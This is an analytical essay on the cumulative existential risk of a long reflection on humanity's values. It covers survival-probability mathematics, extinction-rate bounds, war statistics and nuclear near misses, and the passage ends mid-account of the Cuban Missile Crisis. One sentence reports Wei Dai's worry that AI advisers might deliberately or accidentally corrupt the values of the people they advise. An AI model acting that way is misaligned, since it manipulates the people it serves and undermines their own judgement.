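# Existential risk during a long period of reflection on humanity's values

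## The proposal to wait, and what waiting risks

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting from a few centuries to a million years, in which humanity would work out what is ultimately valuable before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher William MacAskill named the idea in 2018, and two years later Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, made it part of a strategy for humanity. Both men helped to found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The obvious difficulty with their proposal is that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over artificial intelligence could end the reflection at any point, and a longer reflection leaves more years in which one of them might happen.

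### Why leave final values open

The argument for waiting starts from thoughtful people who were confident and wrong. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recall that Immanuel Kant championed democracy and international cooperation while holding that women had no place in civil society and that some races had more moral worth than others. MacAskill's own example is Aristotle, who devoted himself to ethics but defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill infers that people alive today are probably making equally deep mistakes. The argument is persuasive, but it does not show which of our convictions are wrong or that more time would correct them. MacAskill credits ethical reflection with only part of the moral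 progress so far.

A moral disagreement that hardly matters now could come to matter enormously as technological limits disappear. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a podcast interview from September 2018, MacAskill compares two similar moral theories. One holds that we should bring about the best experiences, the other that we should satisfy people's preferences. The two rarely conflict today, because what improves people's experience is mostly what they want anyway. Without technological limits, the best arrangement of things under one theory might look quite different from the best arrangement under the other.

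The case for waiting depends on mistakes being hard to reverse, and two coming choices may be hard to reverse. One is the design of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other is the settlement of space, where the first arrivals might fix how whole regions of the universe develop. MacAskill imagines people simply telling obedient, very capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He calls this reckless, although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to find.

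Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, connect the case for delay to what economists call option value, the value of keeping choices open until better knowledge can guide them. Someone who faces an important irreversible decision, and expects to learn something relevant soon, does well to wait. They add that the people who eventually decide may have different values from the people who waited. Lukas Gloor, quoted at length in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), raises a related doubt. Gloor argues that if careful and modest altruists end up in charge, humanity will already have averted most of the bad futures. The worrying cases are those in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. Gloor still gives option value some weight, and that seems right, but survival keeps options open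 only for whoever is in a position to use them.

### How long, and on whose estimate

In the January 2018 interview, MacAskill described a civilisation that had first cut the risk of extinction to "basically zero" and had far greater intelligence and technology than ours. It would then wait tens of thousands of years before settling the stars or building itself in any one way. He pictured 10 billion people debating the question of value for 10,000 years. When he spoke to the Future of Life Institute that September, he suggested "a million years or something".

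In February 2019, Greaves and colleagues returned to the figure of "perhaps tens of thousands of years". They added that improved cognitive ability might help, and left it as a research question whether humanity is, or ever will be, in a situation that warrants such a pause. That same month Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency (Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*), spoke of thousands or millions of years in the discussion beneath *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), crediting MacAskill's interview for the idea. Dai thought it fairly likely that philosophy would need at least a hundred years, and saw little strategic difference between a hundred and a million. That may be right for the question of whether philosophy can keep pace with AI development, but a million years would expose humanity to catastrophe for ten thousand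 times as long as a hundred.

Ord's proposal is the most modest. In a passage that MichaelA quotes from *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guesses that the reflection would take "centuries (or more)". His model is the Renaissance, an intellectual project that ran for several centuries across many fields while ordinary life went on. He would let people act before the whole inquiry is finished, but before each bold and possibly irreversible act, they should be sufficiently confident of the broad shape of what they are aiming at. He would allow more time for reflection on projects such as settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years anyway.

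These figures rest on a comparison with the length of the future, not on a derivation. MacAskill compares the decision to choosing a career: a person should think for at least a few minutes before committing to one, and for a civilisation that may last billions of years, the equivalent is tens of thousands of years. If the future lasts one billion years, 10,000 years is one part in a hundred thousand, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life. That seems short, but a person runs almost no risk of dying during seven hours spent choosing a career, and the comparison assumes the same of a civilisation during its 10,000 years of reflection.

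### Safety first, then thought

The authors saw this, so their plans put safety first. Ord's strategy has three stages: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving humanity's potential. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained the order by imagining humanity as a single agent whose house is on fire. The agent would put out the fires and fit alarms and sprinklers, then work out how best to use what it owned, and only then start using it.

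Existential security is a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. Ord's definition has an odd consequence, which he described to Wiblin and colleagues. If humanity drifted down a bad path for millions of years and never turned back, though it always could have, it would have failed without suffering an existential catastrophe. An oppressive order that became permanent within a century would count as one, and the catastrophe would occur at the moment the order became permanent.

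Existential security does not require zero risk. *What is existential security*, an essay built around passages from Ord's book, gives his example. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be over 90%. Ord therefore proposes a risk budget for the entire future, which each generation would use sparingly.

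If the first stage succeeds completely, the second is safe by definition, so the danger in waiting is that the first stage falls short. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports a criticism, made by Felix Stocker in 2020 and the economist Robin Hanson in 2021, that nearly eliminating risk would require the kind of large, irreversible decisions the reflection is meant to consider. When a reader asked how anyone could stop individuals from taking fateful steps on their own, MichaelA replied that this amounts to asking how to get the yearly risk low enough for humanity to get through the whole reflection, and that probably nobody has a detailed answer. MichaelA added that a humanity that reached a long reflection would probably have found decent answers on the way, since it would have needed them to get there. That is a fair point, but it offers little reassurance before humanity gets there. MacAskill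 told the Future of Life Institute that he thought humanity was very unlikely to follow this path, because history has few examples of billions of people coordinating so carefully.

MacAskill has since adopted a broader goal than the long reflection. His essay *Viatopia*, published by Forethought in January 2026, coins the term for an intermediate stage at which society is already heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one proposal for what such a stage might look like. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal end and heads for it, and with "protopianism", which fixes the most urgent problem and then the next. Utopianism has a poor record, and protopianism gives no guidance when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once and people must decide, for instance, whether to speed AI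 up for cures and abundance or slow it down for wisdom and security. His provisional list of what a viatopia would need includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. A viatopia sets no fixed length for the reflection, but it has to survive for as long as the reflection takes.

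### A small risk, many times over

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that would end the reflection is one in a thousand each year. That risk looks small in any given year, and few people would reorganise the world over it. But the chance of surviving a thousand such years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the reflection would be more likely to end in catastrophe than in an answer. At the same yearly risk, three centuries would carry a 26% chance of disaster, and MacAskill's 10,000 years would leave about a one in 22,000 chance of reaching the end.

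The one-in-a-thousand figure is a hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point within a whole period. For a working boiler, the hazard rate is the chance that it fails this winter, and the cumulative risk is the chance that it fails at least once before the family moves out. People who judge the annual risk tolerable often have not worked out the cumulative risk.

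The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up the longer people stay in a given condition, such as living on a flood plain or in a world with nuclear arsenals. Doubling the years roughly doubles the exposure. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and the usual example is building a stronger AI. A patient who needs an operation faces the danger of surgery once, whenever it takes place, and may do better to wait for a more experienced surgeon. Waiting adds to a state risk, but it leaves a step risk unchanged, or reduces it if people use the time to prepare.

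Lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or holders of power can no longer be displaced. On a small scale, if someone leaves a fortune to a trust and no later trustee may change its terms, that person's wishes are locked in after their death, however foolish they come to look. The long reflection is meant to prevent lock-in on the largest scale, but it can itself end in lock-in if one party tires of the discussion and seizes control.

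The direct loss from delay is tiny compared with these dangers. Ord notes in *The Precipice* that galaxies are always receding beyond our reach, but that we lose only about one part in five billion of humanity's potential this way each year. At that rate, waiting a million years would forfeit about 0.02%. An existential risk of just one in a million per year would produce an expected annual loss five thousand times as large. For anyone who measures the stakes as Ord does, nearly all the expected loss from waiting therefore comes from existential risk.

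Whether waiting is worth the risk depends on three questions that are easily confused. The first is how large the risk is. The second is whether reflection itself changes the risk. A patient, cautious world might do fewer dangerous things, but an unsettled one might tempt somebody to seize control. The third is how long waiting remains worthwhile, since the errors it corrects are probably most numerous at the start, while the risk may last as long as the discussion does. Someone could find the present risk alarming and still favour a long reflection because they expect a reflecting world to be much safer.

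### Before or after superintelligence

The answers also depend on when the reflection takes place. If humanity delays building superintelligence until it has a better idea of what it wants, the present world's nuclear and biological state risks continue throughout the delay. Every group able to build superintelligence also has to refrain for the whole period, and MacAskill observes in *Viatopia* that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build it. Humanity still faces the danger of building superintelligence at the end, though better preparation may have reduced it.

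In his 2018 statements, MacAskill mostly places the reflection afterwards. AI systems would do moral philosophy, put arguments to people and perhaps create new kinds of moral experience for them to learn from, while humans would make the judgements, at least at first. With such help, the reflection might take far fewer years, which would reduce exposure to risk. Dai doubts that AI would provide this help, arguing that it probably won't be able to if people have made little progress on how to tell good philosophy from bad by the time AI reaches human level. Dai also argues that AI systems might corrupt the values of the people they advise, deliberately or by accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he saw no reason to expect AI to widen the gap between technology and philosophy and that it might even narrow it, though he called his intuitions on the matter fragile.

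Once humanity has built superintelligence, the remaining hazards are different. MacAskill most fears a sudden leap in AI that gives a very small group enormous power, so that its idiosyncratic preferences determine the long-run future. This could happen without anyone dying. The eighty-year record with nuclear weapons is directly relevant to a reflection held before superintelligence, but only slightly relevant to one held after it.

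## Probability theory: how small yearly risks add up over centuries

The hazards differ before and after superintelligence, but the same arithmetic turns either set into a chance of finishing the reflection. As in the earlier thousand-year example, the yearly chances of survival multiply. If the hazard rate is h₁ in year 1, h₂ in year 2 and so on, the probability of surviving T years is

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

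When h is small, 1 − h is almost exactly e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the product becomes e raised to minus the sum of the yearly rates. At a constant rate h that sum is hT, which gives

S(T) = exp(−hT)

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x. If the rate changes over time, picture it as a curve. The sum becomes the area under the curve up to year T:

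S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

If the area under the risk curve up to year T is 0.05, the chance of surviving to that year is 95%. At an area of 0.7 the chance is roughly even, and at 1 it is 37%. The shape of the curve doesn't affect this chance, so a short, dangerous period and a long, mildly dangerous one are equally likely to end the reflection if the area under the curve is the same for both.

| Hazard rate per year | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
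|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because only the product of rate and time matters. A world with a tenth of the yearly risk can wait ten times as long at the same overall risk. The average survival time can mislead because a few very long survivals pull it up. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average but would have a 50% chance of being gone within 693 years.

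Anyone planning a reflection would want to choose an acceptable chance of survival, S, over T years and calculate the yearly rate it requires, h = −ln(S)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the rate must be about 5 in a million per year. The same chance of lasting three centuries, the low end of Ord's range, would allow about 170 in a million, and MacAskill's million years would require about one in 20 million.

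That allowance has to cover every source of catastrophe together, because hazard rates from separate sources add. Suppose the total is 0.1% a year and engineered pandemics account for a fifth of it. Eliminating them would raise the chance of surviving a thousand years from 37% to 45%. That gain is worthwhile, but the remaining risks would still probably end the reflection within that time.

### A rate that falls

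A constant rate above zero always wins eventually, since hT grows without limit. A falling rate need not. Take a rate that starts at 0.18% a year, roughly what Ord's estimate of one in six for this century implies, and halves every 50 years. The total area under that curve, out to infinity, is the starting rate times the halving time divided by ln 2:

0.0018 × 50 / 0.693 ≈ 0.13

The cumulative risk is 1 − exp(−0.13), or about 12%, however long the reflection lasts. About 9 percentage points of that come in the first century, and nearly all of it comes in the first three. Someone who trusted this curve would see almost no difference in risk between reflecting for 300 years and for 10,000. If the rate instead stayed at 0.18% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 66 million.

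Total risk rises fairly modestly if the yearly rate falls more slowly. If the rate halves every century instead of every half-century, total risk goes from 12% to 23%. A risk that never goes away has a much larger effect. Adding a permanent 0.01% a year to the original curve lowers the chance of surviving 10,000 years from 88% to 32%. So over a long reflection, the level at which yearly risk settles can matter more than how dangerous the first decades are.

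In general, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. A rate that keeps falling may not be enough. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. That series has no finite sum, so extinction or some other existential catastrophe is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that humanity would have a 95% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 91% chance of lasting a million, and the chance would not fall to 50% for nearly 10^30 centuries. For a reflection with an end date, the chance of survival depends only on the area up to that date.

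None of this gives a reason to expect the rate to fall. The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high now but will soon drop permanently to a very low level. This is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far have assumed that the yearly rate is known, but it isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the true rate is 0.2% a year and an even chance that it is nearly zero, say one in a billion. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 13.5% at the higher rate and practically 100% at the lower one, so the overall chance is the average of the two, about 57%. Putting the average rate of 0.1% into the formula would give 37%, which is too low.

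When the yearly risk is uncertain, averaging its possible values before calculating long-term survival always understates the chance of survival. This is because the chance of survival falls steeply at first as the yearly risk rises, then levels off. If survival is already unlikely, doubling the yearly risk lowers the chance only a little, while eliminating the risk raises it a lot.

Uncertainty spread over a continuous range of hazard rates has a similar effect. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) describes Sozou's 1998 proposal to treat the unknown hazard rate as drawn from an exponential distribution, in which higher rates are progressively less likely. If the mean of that distribution is m, the survival probability is 1/(1 + mT), which falls far more slowly than exp(−mT), as the last column shows.

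| Years | Rate certainly 0.1% | Even chance of 0.2% or nearly zero | Exponential spread, mean 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 50.0% | 9.1% |

The uncertainty hardly matters over one century, but over a hundred centuries it matters more than anything else in the calculation. The kind of uncertainty also matters, because the last two columns have the same mean but their results differ by a factor of more than five.

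The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought was at least ten times too high. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers someone who finds the two views equally credible. If Ng's figure is taken to be exactly a tenth of Stern's, that person should expect about an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Using the average of the two yearly rates instead would give 0.4%.

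### Weitzman's result

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general rule in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He wanted to know how to value benefits that arrive centuries later, such as those of slowing climate change, when nobody knows what interest rates will be by then. The rule also applies to survival because a survival probability can act as a discount. Said notes that a promised reward with a 60% chance of arriving is worth 60% of its face value.

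Weitzman supposes several scenarios, each with a probability p and a rate r, so that a dollar at time t is worth exp(−rt) today. He averages these discount factors, rather than the rates, and calculates the rate at which the average is shrinking at time t. This combined rate is a weighted average of the scenarios' rates, with weights proportional to p × exp(−rt). As t grows, the weight on every higher-rate scenario shrinks exponentially relative to the weight on the lowest-rate one, so the combined rate approaches the lowest rate. If the rate in each scenario is constant, the combined rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates, so it falls faster when people disagree more about the rate.

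Economists argued for years about whether discount factors were the right thing to average. This dispute doesn't arise for survival, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each possibility, weighted by how likely each possibility is.

On this reading, Weitzman's weights are the probabilities that a rational observer would give to each rate after learning that humanity had survived until time t. In the even-chance example, a thousand years of survival would cut the probability of the dangerous world from 50% to 12%, and the expected hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.024% a year. The expected rate falls because the survivors have learned that they probably live in the safe world, not because either world has become safer.

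In *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022), Carl Shulman used Weitzman's result to answer an essay's argument that the long-run catastrophe rate is positive and that people today can do little to change it, which would make humanity's expected future quite short. Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a stable condition in which the rate is close to zero. If so, uncertainty about getting there reduces humanity's expected future by a constant factor of about two, instead of compounding every century. Concluding that long survival is hopeless would require overwhelming confidence ("99%+++") that civilisation will never reach such a condition.

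The logic is sound, but it depends on the low rate lasting. Weitzman acknowledges that if low rates can persist for a very long time but not forever, his result holds for the far future but fails for a still more distant one. Similarly, a safe world with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of becoming unsafe would have only a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000 years.

### Risk per century and risk over the whole period

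Thinking about risk over the whole period can hide how hard it is to survive that long. The philosopher David Thorstad illustrates this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) with a calculation by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10^16 future lives. He concluded that even a cut in existential risk that sounds trivial, a millionth of one percentage point, would be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation.

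Thorstad replies that the relevant risk is cumulative risk over ten million centuries. If r is the risk per century, cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, r must be below about two in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but his formula yields 1.8.) Many longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, put the present risk at 15 to 20% per century, about a hundred thousand times higher. So even a minuscule reduction in cumulative risk requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century. Thorstad adds that cumulative risk is mostly beyond our control anyway, since people today may be able to lower the risk in this century or the next but can do much less about the risk a million centuries from now.

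Both points apply to the long reflection, though the numbers are less extreme. A 10,000-year plan with a 5% chance of disaster is more demanding than it sounds. It requires a risk of about 0.05% per century, more than 300 times lower than Ord's figure for this century, for a hundred centuries in a row. The people who begin the reflection would control only the first one or two of those centuries.

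*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023) presented a shorter version of the argument online, and several readers objected to its constant rate of risk. Joe Benton thought there was a substantial probability of a short dangerous period followed by a much longer safe one. Dan Keys gave an example in which humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the next billion. Raising the overall chance by Bostrom's one in a hundred million then means raising the 1% to 1.01%, without having to lower the risk in every later century. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that Bostrom's small reduction must really be a huge one, though it works only if humanity already has the 0.01% chance of surviving the later period.

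Thorstad answered that a constant rate is best read as a rough average across centuries, which is reasonable if the risk varies little and poor if it varies a lot. He added that the average makes the future look too valuable if most of the danger comes early, because an early catastrophe destroys more. The timing matters less for a reflection that is useful only once it is finished. Averaging the hazard rate over the years of a single known future leaves the area under the hazard curve, and so the chance of finishing, unchanged, but it is a serious error to average the rate across rival guesses about which future we are in.

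Shulman's argument applies here. When Mathers (2025) asked readers *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed to a response by Shulman. A blogger writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2025) made a similar case with numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there. Together these make preventing a catastrophe today a hundred times less valuable, but that reduction matters little when 10^52 future lives are possible.

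In a reply quoted by a reader in the discussion that Mathers started, Thorstad says that defenders of longtermism can concede a few orders of magnitude to any one objection, but their case may not survive the combined loss from all of them. He also told his online critics that a probability is a claim that needs an argument. He is surely right. Weitzman's theorem shows what follows from a 50% or 10% chance of near-zero risk, but it gives no reason to believe either number.

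A lower chance of survival is a bigger problem for the long reflection than for Shulman's argument about expected value. Shulman can accept a halving of the future's expected value because an astronomical amount would remain. For someone deciding whether to wait 10,000 years, the same halving means an even chance that the reflection never finishes, and a hundredfold reduction would leave a 1% chance that it does. Shulman's reply therefore defeats the claim that long survival is hopeless, but leaves open whether it is likely enough to plan around. Over 10,000 years, the chance of success is roughly the chance that the world soon reaches a hazard rate well below one in 10,000 a year and stays there.

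### Why the years are not independent

The product at the start of this section does not require the years to be independent, because each year's hazard rate is conditional on survival up to that year. People go wrong when they use this year's rate for every later year.

That assumption fails when the rate is uncertain. In the even-chance example, humanity has a 68% chance of surviving the first 500 years and a 57% chance of surviving a thousand, higher than the 47% obtained by squaring 68%. The chance is higher because a civilisation that has survived 500 years is probably in the safer world, so it has an 83% chance of surviving the next 500.

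Step risks, which arise when humanity takes a particular step, depart even further from the assumption of a constant yearly risk. Suppose humanity builds superintelligence once, this century, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Treating this as a 10% risk per century would give a 65% risk over a thousand years, when the risk from this source is still 10%. Some feared dangers may not exist at all. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Talbot Page's remark that for such dangers "there is only one 'trial.'" If superintelligence is impossible, it will remain impossible in every later century. The same essay acknowledges that some risk might continue after humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence, unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. A civilisation that keeps inventing things during its reflection may also take many risky steps, and the total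 risk would then grow with time again.

These corrections mostly make long survival look more likely than a constant rate suggests. But danger tends to cluster, since one crisis can last for years or set off another, so an estimate based on an ordinary year makes survival look more likely than it is. Suppose a century has 99 quiet years with a 0.01% risk each and one year of acute crisis with a 5% risk. Extrapolating from a quiet year gives a risk of about 1% for the century, but the true risk is about 6%, most of it from the crisis year.

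## The historical record: extinctions, wars, pandemics and near misses

The survival formula requires a hazard rate. No existential catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers can't calculate the rate by dividing the number of past cases by the number of years. They have instead looked at how long humans and other species have lasted, and how often lesser disasters have struck.

### Two million years without extinction

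Fossils from Ethiopia indicate that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked which extinction rates are compatible with this record. A high constant rate would make 200,000 years of survival very improbable. Because the method doesn't rely on a list of hazards, it also covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of.

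The upper limit on the extinction rate depends on how improbable a survival record must be before it is rejected. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, humans would have had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so higher rates can be ruled out with only modest confidence. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

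| Years survived so far | Chance of surviving that long at the bound | Upper bound on yearly risk | Survival over 10,000 years at the bound | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | one in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 50% | practically zero |
| 200,000 | one in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 89% | 0.001% |
| 2 million | one in a million | 1 in 140,000 | 93% | 0.1% |
| 2 million | one in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 98.9% | 32% |

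Even at the lowest of these rates, humanity would have only about a one-in-three chance of avoiding natural extinction during MacAskill's million-year reflection. But that rate is an upper bound, set where the chance of surviving two million years is one in ten. The chance of surviving half as long is therefore the square root of one in ten, or 32%. The true rate may be far lower, because even a species in no danger would get the same bound after surviving two million years.

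Cross-checks against other species and past mass extinctions give a better idea of the true rate. Estimates from mammal fossils run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is above the tightest bound but well within the looser ones. Another estimate is 0.4, which would give a species a 67% chance of lasting a million years. The median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions are rarer, with 18 in the fossil record over 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. If they were the only natural danger and each would kill all humans, humanity would still have a 97% chance of surviving a million years.

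For humanity, 97% is probably closer to the truth than 32%. Most species die out for more ordinary reasons, such as a changing habitat or a better competitor, and humans are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything. Supervolcanoes are the main complication, since one recent estimate is that an eruption of over 1,000 cubic kilometres occurs every 17,000 years. *Homo sapiens* survived a much larger one at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that Toba cut the human population to about 1,000. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most great apes show no population collapse at the time.

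Natural extinction is a minor worry over 10,000 years. Even at 1 in 870,000 a year, it would use up about a fifth of the 5% risk that a 95% chance of success allows. A million-year reflection would need a rate of about 1 in 20 million a year. Humans would need a track record of about 45 million years to establish that rate by this method, even at the one-in-ten standard.

These bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Two million years of survival is almost no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, because they have existed for only about eighty years.

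### What survivors can observe

However dangerous the past was, anyone who investigates it will find that their own ancestors survived. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* describes this as an observation selection effect and proposes an upper bound on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that avoids it. The effect can be large. Suppose some kind of disaster strikes half of all planets like Earth, and nine times in ten it prevents intelligent life from appearing. Only about 9% of the planets with observers will have had the disaster. Observers who took 9% for the true frequency would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

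Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is weaker evidence of safety if it took most of that time for anyone able to study the question to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language, writing or science, before they could work out how long their species had existed. They then recalculated their bounds on the extinction rate under four models of when that step occurs.

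In the simplest model, the step is a chance event that is equally likely in any year. However rare the event, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The bias is small because scientists would find a short history behind them if the extinction rate were high. For example, if human lineages typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would have done so within about 1,000 years.

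In one of two other models, the step becomes more likely as time passes, and in the other it consists of several steps in sequence. Both allow more bias, but they overturn the result only if it was almost impossible for observers to appear early. For 200,000 years to be a typical wait at the 1-in-14,000 rate, the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years would have to be below one in a trillion.

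The result fails completely in the last model, where observers always take a fixed time to appear. If that time is 200,000 years, a 200,000-year record carries no information, because no observers could have existed sooner. The paper calls this model implausible, since biological and cultural change always involves some chance. It also cites artwork and advanced tools that appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. These finds are good evidence that modern behaviour could have come early, but weaker evidence that science could have. The mammal data provide a separate check, because the extinction of other species long ago mostly had no effect on whether humans would be here to notice it.

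The effect is weaker for lesser disasters. A nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left survivors to record it, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is fairly ordinary, though limited, evidence.

### Has war declined?

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test a model that the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century. In this model, wars break out at random at a constant rate, and their sizes follow a power law, so most are small and a very few are enormous. The data fit the model well. A new war began every 1.9 years on average, and half of all wars killed fewer than about 8,000 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

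No later war has come close to that figure, and many scholars call the period since 1945 the "long peace". To test whether chance could explain it, Clauset counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated histories with no trend, drawing each war's size at random from the historical list. A stretch at least as long and as peaceful appeared in 62% of them. By this test, the long peace would have to last about another century before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance.

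The same model gives a 43% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. If that chance stayed the same throughout a thousand-year reflection, at least one such war would be almost certain.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps were so irregular that sixty years without one is little evidence that the risk has fallen. They also found that past averages understate the danger, because the very worst wars are too rare to have happened yet. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, they estimated that the true average death toll is about twice the recorded average.

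But with so few large wars, these tests could easily miss a real change. Clauset acknowledges this, and concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of every size instead of only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change for the better. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found shifts around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) reports breaks at 1913 and 1946, but its algorithm was set to give extra weight to dates near 1914 and 1939, so this is weak confirmation.

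The answer also depends on whether deaths are divided by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found evidence of a decline only after making that adjustment. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that the adjustment nearly always produces an apparent decline, even if the causes of war haven't changed. He is right about the causes, but for humanity's survival the share of people killed matters more than the number, and a war of constant size threatens a smaller share of a larger population.

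Together, these studies suggest that large wars probably became less likely around 1950, but chance could still explain the whole record. It is even harder to tell whether the great powers became more peaceful towards each other, because wars between them were always rare. Clauset suggests that the mainly European powers may really have become more peaceful while wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia kept the world total up.

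Uppsala University's conflict database, *UCDP* (2026), recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war.

No one can tell early on which wars will stay small, either. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how annual deaths changed within wars between 1946 and 2008 in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as an equally large fall. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but they found a persistent risk of further escalation in wars between states. This contrast is tentative because the data included only 18 interstate conflicts that lasted more than a year.

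### Nuclear near misses

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for eighty-odd years. By the one-in-ten standard, that record puts an upper bound of just under 3% on the yearly chance of nuclear war. This limit is very loose, because at 3% a year there would be only about a 5% chance of getting through a century without nuclear war.

Near misses seem to offer more data. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but it does not calculate a probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came. In one account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the commander of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another account, Arkhipov calmed the commander down and the submarine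 was never close to firing.

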